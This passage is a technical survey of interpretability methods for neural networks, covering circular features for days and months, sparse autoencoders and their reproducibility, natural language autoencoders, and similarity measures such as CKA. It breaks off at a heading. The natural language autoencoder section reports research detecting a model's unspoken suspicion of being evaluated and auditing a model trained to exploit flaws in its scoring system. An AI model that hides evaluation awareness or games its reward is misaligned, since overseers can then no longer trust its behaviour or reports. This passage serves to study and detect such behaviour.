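Estimates of dimension do not identify the shape of the data. To find particular shapes, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) first defines when several dimensions belong to a single feature. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and different dog breeds might never be active together. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other however the axes are rotated. If cos t is 1, for example, sin t must be 0.

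Real activations rarely fit such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, which is zero when the parts are independent. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, the plots for three groups showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 on the two scores combined. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.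 Few other groups had a recognisable shape, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

Questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

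The researchers trained a linear probe to read a day's position on the circle from the first five principal components at that day's token. They then moved the position from, say, Monday to Thursday and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one for Thursday. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle determined which day the model used.

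These tests show that the model uses the circle to identify which day or month the question mentions, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The main evidence comes from copying part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the month question's sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The addition relies on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 account for most of that layer's contribution to these sums, and removing them lowered accuracy on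 ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

### Shapes predicted in advance

A shape that researchers predicted is stronger evidence than one they noticed while browsing plots. One such prediction concerns a hidden Markov model, a process that switches at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing different symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every symbol. Together, they are called the belief state.

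Suppose states A and B are equally likely at first, and A produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After a 1, the probability of A rises to 0.8. If the process then switches state with probability 0.1, the probability of A falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With three states, the probabilities add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

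Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Shai and others trained a transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model. They used regression to look for a linear map from the transformer's activations to the belief states, and found the predicted fractal. The result is hard to dismiss as chance because the theory predicts the position of every point. But the researchers already knew the hidden states of this artificial process, and nobody has a list of such states for ordinary language.

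For language, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive circles from how often words appear near each other. They studied word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from these co-occurrences alone. The principal components of the embeddings are approximately the eigenvectors of a table showing how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. Suppose the table for the four seasons is:

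| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each entry depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. After centring, the two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). They give winter the coordinates (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1), which puts the seasons in order around a circle. For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The lowest-frequency pair forms the circle, and higher-frequency waves add smaller ripples. Years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open, rippled curve.

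Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia data, and the embeddings of the months still formed a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so they carry enough information to put the months in order. The circle therefore comes from a pattern shared by many words. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match the activations of large language models.

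This account helps explain how GPT-2 can represent weekdays as a circle and still fail at weekday arithmetic. A model can learn the shape from the statistics of its training text without learning to calculate with it.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two major or minor chords occur together depends mostly on their musical relationship. A co-occurrence table constructed by assuming perfect symmetry explains 82% of the variance in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. The predicted embedding closely matches the actual one and contains the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory.

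Storan and colleagues also reanalysed activations for 188 stars and constellations, which other researchers had found to lie on a sphere. The theory implies additional components that vary more finely across the sky, and these appeared in the expected order in five of seven models. The evidence that this shape comes from text is weaker. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had almost no relation to distance in the sky. They therefore used four astronomy books, chosen from 24 because their co-occurrences did reflect distance. About one of the 24 would pass their test by chance, so four is more than expected. But choosing the books this way made it likely that they would find some trace of the sphere.

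### Two-dimensional maps

When researchers do not know what shape to look for, they often flatten the activations into a two-dimensional map with a method such as t-SNE or UMAP. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points on a plane, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart.

An activation atlas turns such a map into pictures. To make one for the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers recorded the activations at one random location in each of a million images and flattened them into a map. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image that would produce that average. Across the atlas for one layer, the images changed from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet on different kinds of ground, and finally to beaches and water.

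Some distortion is unavoidable. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. UMAP and t-SNE prioritize keeping close neighbours together, so points that are next to each other on the map are usually similar. Some neighbours can still be separated, as happens when a sphere is flattened.

Longer distances are much less reliable. A wide gap between two groups does not mean they are very different, and two groups equally far from a third on the map may not be equally similar to it. A group's size and density on the map are also unreliable, because UMAP measures distance relative to each point's surroundings and can make a tight cluster look as spread out as a loose one. Analysts can check an apparent gap by measuring distances between the original activations and by redrawing the map with different settings and random starting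 positions.

Maps can still suggest hypotheses to test on the network itself. An atlas comparing grey whales with great white sharks contained a pattern that looked like a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the network switched to the intended class about two times in five.

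## Splitting activations into sparse features

Researchers found the weekday and month circles by starting with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks widely used to split activations into parts that people can describe. An SAE usually reconstructs the activations well, but it is much harder to show that its learned dictionary is not just one convenient way to divide them.

### A family of factorisations

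SAEs belong to a family of methods that write the activation matrix X approximately as the product of two other matrices:

X ≈ ZD

Each row of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the amount of every direction in one token's activations. The methods place different constraints on Z and D. PCA requires perpendicular directions, whereas independent component analysis aims for statistically independent amounts. Non-negative factorisation allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so contributions from different directions cannot cancel.

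These methods normally find no more directions than there are units, which is too few if the network uses superposition. In the earlier example, two units represent three features, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If each token contains exactly one feature and all three are equally common, both units have a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is 0. The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the feature directions from any others, and it can return only two directions.

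An overcomplete dictionary has more entries than there are units, so it can include all three directions, but it can also rebuild the same activations in many ways. The three directions add up to zero, so the amounts (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all produce the vector (1, 0). Sparse methods select the first of these solutions because it uses only one entry. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used this idea to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

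### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE computes the amounts z from an activation vector x with an encoder, and rebuilds the vector with a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, usually scaled to length 1. In the original design, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the amounts and pushes many of them to zero.

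The penalty also makes the remaining amounts too small. Suppose x lies along one feature's direction and has length 3. The loss is then (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE outputs 2.5 instead of 3, and it would set any feature with a true amount below 0.5 to zero.

A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero, so it can output the full 3. But it uses the same number of features, k, for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe.

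These dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the 2,304 residual-stream units of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active per token.

### How researchers judge a feature

Many learned features have a clear theme. One feature in Pythia-160M fires on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", and another on percent signs. In Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires most strongly on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority".

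Researchers judge a whole SAE by its variance explained and by how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. They judge individual features mainly in three ways:

- **Automatic interpretability.** This is the same kind of description test that researchers use on neurons. Korznikov and colleagues ran it on 100 passages per feature, half of which activated the feature.
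- **Sparse probing.** This measures how well one feature, or a few, can predict a known label such as the language or sentiment of a text.
- **Causal editing.** Researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

Higher scores do not always mean a better SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that some standard scores fall as training continues. For example, in one setting in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training data from 5 to 50 million tokens raised the interpretability score only from 0.668 to 0.684 and the probing score from 0.730 to 0.741. A score for avoiding absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead, fell from 0.676 to 0.510.

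### How many features recur

If SAEs recover a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs to make their average cosine similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

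Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.07.

SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%, but even with nine of them, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

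A feature without a match in the other SAE can still look meaningful. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and fired on short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

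Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%. This is much higher than the Llama figure, but the model and the dictionary were smaller, and only the decoder directions had to match. The type of SAE also made a large difference:

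| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty therefore makes features much more reproducible but worsens reconstruction. More training data helps TopK only up to a point, since about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

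Unstable features fire less often than stable ones and tend to respond to spelling or punctuation. Removing a random set of unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features. But the unstable features of different SAEs largely span the same subspace, so they are not pure noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Features outside the plane recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time. Such a plane is enough to make features unstable, though real SAEs may have other sources of instability.

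### Why the most important features can be the least reproducible

In seven of ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the features that mattered most to the model were less likely to recur, contrary to what one would expect. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of each model, with 64 active features per token, and ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero.

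In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the five worst-affected models, including GPT-2, the average ranged from 43.5 to 48. The pattern disappears further down the ranking. Over all features, importance and reproducibility are weakly positively correlated, which is consistent with the finding that stable features usually matter more.

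The cause is the massive activations, which put most of the variance in these layers on PC1. An SAE has to reconstruct PC1 accurately, and many sets of features can do this. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and a token has the activations (60, 0, 0). One feature along PC1 with a strength of 60 reconstructs them exactly. Two features at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) with a strength of 50 each also do, because their contributions to the second unit, 40 and −40, cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), each of which has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either feature in the first pair.

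Under TopK, all three solutions are equally good as long as k is at least 2. But removing one feature of a pair leaves its partner's 40 or −40 in a unit that should be zero. The removed feature then looks very important, even though a different run works without it. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. In four models, this did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

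An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its amount is 60, while the amounts for a pair add up to 100. Adding this penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the recurrence rate of the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma models had little room for improvement because their shares were already 87% and 92%. The new SAEs also reconstructed the rest of the activations better and disrupted the models less, by up to 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For an existing SAE, it is enough to rank only the features whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is below 0.01. This excludes at most 4% of the features and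 brings the share to 77.5–96%.

These remedies correct the ranking but do not make SAEs reproducible in general. Only 44 to 68% of features in the whole dictionary recurred after PC1 was removed, about the same as before. The size of the problem also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan ignored the first position of each text in GPT-2, the share rose from 5.5 to 70% without retraining. Replacing a feature's positive values with others from its own range, rather than with zero, gave 83% in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

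### How 99.96% can hide an error of 33%

PC1 also distorts variance explained. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the overall error is

total error = w × (error on PC1) + (1 − w) × (error on the rest),

where each error is the fraction of variance that the SAE fails to reproduce. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%. Scale the total variance to 100,000, so that PC1 has 99,888 and everything else has 112. The SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly but misses 33% of the rest, which is 37. The total error is 37/100,000, or 0.037%, and the variance explained is 99.96%.

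The total error therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), or roughly 890. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would still score 99.89%.

This factor varies widely among published SAEs. Its median is about 99 for a set of SAEs for Qwen models, but about 1.03 without the tokens that have extremely long vectors. The median is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and at most 1.05 for several older collections, partly because their makers normalised the activations.

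Even when PC1 is left out, SAEs explain more variance than PCA with the same number of coefficients. In GPT-2, with 64 coefficients per token, the 64 principal components after PC1 leave 54% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token lowers this to 36%, and the SAE lowers it to 14%.

### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used networks with random weights as a null model for SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages fitted that description.

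In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was narrower in larger models. The two sets of features often explained similar amounts of variance too.

This is probably because a random network still gives each word the same starting vector every time it occurs. Different words stay distinguishable, so the SAE can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature fired on the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches, simulators or sports shoes. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained network a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, the scores fell almost to chance.

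A high score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that the network learned the feature in training. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the SAE features of trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers had more abstract features, but in random networks it stayed low.

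Later work offers other ways to tell trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of features from a random GPT-2 could score highly, but that few of the features recurred between runs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's units, without training an SAE. Of 175 concepts, none met its threshold for detection in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. This suggests that some methods give few false positives on random networks, although the test used only one random version of each model.

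Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. This SAE's feature descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and it did as well or better at causal editing. However, a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so this SAE could still learn a good deal. When the decoder directions were fixed, variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to 0.6. Sparse probing was the least informative test. Even the SAE with fixed decoder directions could match a normal SAE on it, because with so many features to choose from, some will predict almost any label.

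Artificial data let researchers check an SAE's features against the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

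### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from the description alone. The loss is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed vectors. The method first scales all activations to length 1 so that a few very long vectors cannot dominate the loss.

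Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarize what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave a variance explained of 0.3–0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the vector more accurately, while the reconstructor kept learning from those descriptions. This raised the variance explained to 0.6–0.8.

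The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions also became more informative over the course of training, as measured by five tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. False statements about the input remained common throughout training, more so in specific details than in general themes. For example, a description might correctly identify a text as Korean history but name a source that does not appear in the text. Statements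 that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

Some descriptions identify information that affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The change succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

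The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They checked descriptions at 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

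In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on knowledge already in its own weights.

A general weakness of the method is that the verbalizer, a full language model, may add inferences that the activation does not contain. By contrast, an SAE's encoder is a much simpler calculation. The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens.

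## Comparing the activations of two layers or two networks

Just as two SAEs can divide the same activations into different features, two networks can hold the same information in different units. The networks may also have different numbers of units, and matching single neurons misses information that one network spreads over several neurons. But if both networks process the same inputs in the same order, the rows of their activation matrices correspond, and researchers use this correspondence to calculate a single score for how similar two layers are. These scores are the main evidence in a dispute over whether large networks are all converging on one way of representing the world.

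### Four measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted combination of the first layer's units and a weighted combination of the second layer's units that correlate as highly as possible. It then finds further pairs of combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to give a score. Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling some of its units doesn't change the score, because the weights can take any values.

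Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that this freedom is too great. Networks trained from different random starting weights have similar large principal components, so the amount of variance along a direction carries information that CCA discards. CCA is also uninformative when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, some weighted combination of the units can reproduce almost any list of 1,000 values, so the correlations are perfect whatever the two networks represent. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with the same freedom has this problem. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, reduces the problem by keeping only the largest principal components.

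Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two networks without matching their units. For each network, it lists the distances between the activations for every pair of inputs, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists. With 1,024 inputs, each list has 523,776 distances.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of inputs, but it uses dot products instead of distances. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices of the two layers, the linear version is

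CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals the cosine similarity between two tables, each containing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in one layer.

Suppose that on four inputs, unit u has the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and unit v has the values (1, −1, 1, −1). The first layer contains both units and the second contains only u. YᵀX is then (4, 0), XᵀX has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and YᵀY is 4, so

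CKA = 16 / (√32 × 4) = 0.71.

Rotating the first layer leaves the score at 0.71. Adding an exact copy of v lowers it to 0.45, although the copy contains no new information, and multiplying v by 10 lowers it to 0.01. CCA gives a score of 1 in all these cases, because the first layer always contains u. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that aligned networks need not have a high CKA or RSA score. The sensitivity to copies and scaling matters in practice because transformers have both near-duplicate neurons and massive activations.

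The fourth measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network, then averages the fraction of neighbours the two networks share over all inputs. If three of an input's ten neighbours are the same in both networks, that input scores 0.3. The score depends only on which inputs are among the k nearest, not on their exact distances.

All four scores stay the same when someone multiplies a whole layer by a constant. They differ in how they respond to other changes (assuming that RSA uses ordinary straight-line distances):

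| Measure | Rotating a layer | Rescaling single units | Stretching distances but keeping their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Same score | Same score | Different score |
| RSA | Same score | Different score | Same score |
| Linear CKA | Same score | Different score | Different score |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Same score | Different score | Same score |

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on networks that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA identified which layers corresponded to each other, whereas the earlier measures failed to. They also report that wider networks learn more similar representations, a kind of result that needs to be compared with a null model.

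### Wide layers look similar by chance

For two independent random matrices with n inputs and d units each, linear CKA is approximately

d / (n + d + 1).

This is the equal-width case of a formula that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) discuss in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Two unrelated layers with 1,000 units each score 0.50 on 1,000 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000 inputs.

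The similarity comes from the diagonal of the dot-product tables, which holds each input's dot product with itself. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 random units of variance 1, each diagonal entry is about 1,000, while the other entries are typically about 32 in size. The squares of the 1,000 diagonal entries add up to about a billion, and so do the squares of the roughly one million other entries. Because the two networks' tables match on the diagonal and are unrelated everywhere else, their cosine similarity is about a half.

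Real activations are not independent random numbers, but there is an exact formula for them too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after random re-pairing of the inputs as

√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, measured by the participation ratio. In the earlier example of noise, 1,000 units recorded on 4,000 tokens had an effective dimension of about 800. Two such layers would have a chance score of 800/3,999, or 0.20, and the first formula gives the same value. Real layers often have a much lower effective dimension than their width, so their chance scores are lower as well.

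The mutual nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, regardless of layer width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, each neighbour in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score is about 0.0098.

Murphy and colleagues show how the width problem can mislead researchers who compare networks with brains. They compared two image classifiers with functional MRI and magnetoencephalography recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. CKA was high even after they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. For magnetoencephalography, the shuffled data scored as high as the real data. A debiased version of CKA, which corrects for the diagonal, gave zero for shuffled data. On the real data, its score was slightly positive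 for functional MRI but not for magnetoencephalography.

Width also inflates the scores of layers that are truly similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that, with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA between two layers can approach 1 as they get wider, even if their true CKA is 0.25.

### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks should correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. As with choosing the best match for a single neuron, choosing the highest score inflates the result even when the networks are unrelated. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the pairs' scores were due to chance, independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the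 mean.

Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest similarity among those pairs tends to be greater by chance. The resemblance between neighbouring layers reduces this effect but does not remove it. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models using random numbers, and the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with 2. Correcting the score for each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, and both differences can make them look more alike regardless of what they have learned.

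### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim based on such scores in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and even on different kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

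They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which images and text each record events without losing any information. In this world, certain learners end up with vectors whose dot products equal, up to a constant,

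log(how often two events occur together / how often they would by chance).

If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the dot product of their representations is log 4, or 1.39. The frequencies are the same whether a network learns from images or from text, so both networks should learn the same dot products. Such co-occurrence statistics also explain why months form a circle in word embeddings.

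Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, with each row of the data being an image for one network and its caption for the other. They compared each row's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks and used the pair of layers that matched best. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

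The highest score was only 0.16, so images and captions shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is about 16 times the chance score but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They had first tried CKA, which showed "a very weak trend", and argue that it is too strict because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be important. However, according to the theoretical argument, networks will agree on all distances, including that one, so shared neighbours are much weaker evidence for it.

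### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis again with a null model that accounts for both width and depth. Their method works with any similarity measure that has a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
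3. Recompute all the layer pairs and again keep the highest score.
4. Repeat the shuffling, for example 200 times, and put the real score and the shuffled ones in order. The threshold is the score 95% of the way up the list.
5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by the maximum minus the threshold. Negative results become zero.

If the real score is 0.6, the threshold is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. Two identical layers still score 1. Shuffling changes only which images are matched with which captions, so the networks' width, depth and activations stay the same.

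Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They also tried a version of CKA that emphasises short distances, and found no agreement after calibration. With more capable language models, the two models' activations were more similar in which inputs were close together, but not in how close they were.

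Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods. It is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agree on all distances must also have the same neighbours. The researchers found the same pattern when comparing language models with video models.

### Can calibration hide a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the drop in CKA may come from calibrating the best of many layers. The highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers. Suppose layer A of a small language model has a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a chance score of 0.10, while layer B has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance score of 0.35. The best real score comes from layer A, but layer B sets the threshold at about 0.35, so the calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.23.

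In a larger model, layer A has a CKA of 0.55 and the same chance score as before, but layer B's chance score has risen to 0.45. The calibrated score falls to 0.10/0.55, or 0.18, although layer A's score would have risen from 0.44 to 0.50 if it had been calibrated on its own.

To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with each of 17 vision models, and averaged the results:

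| Language models | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the CKA scores grew faster than the largest chance score. When the researchers instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

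The evidence for this serious objection is limited. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to persist if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed there too, to −0.88. A threshold set by the wrong layer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Neighbours and distances

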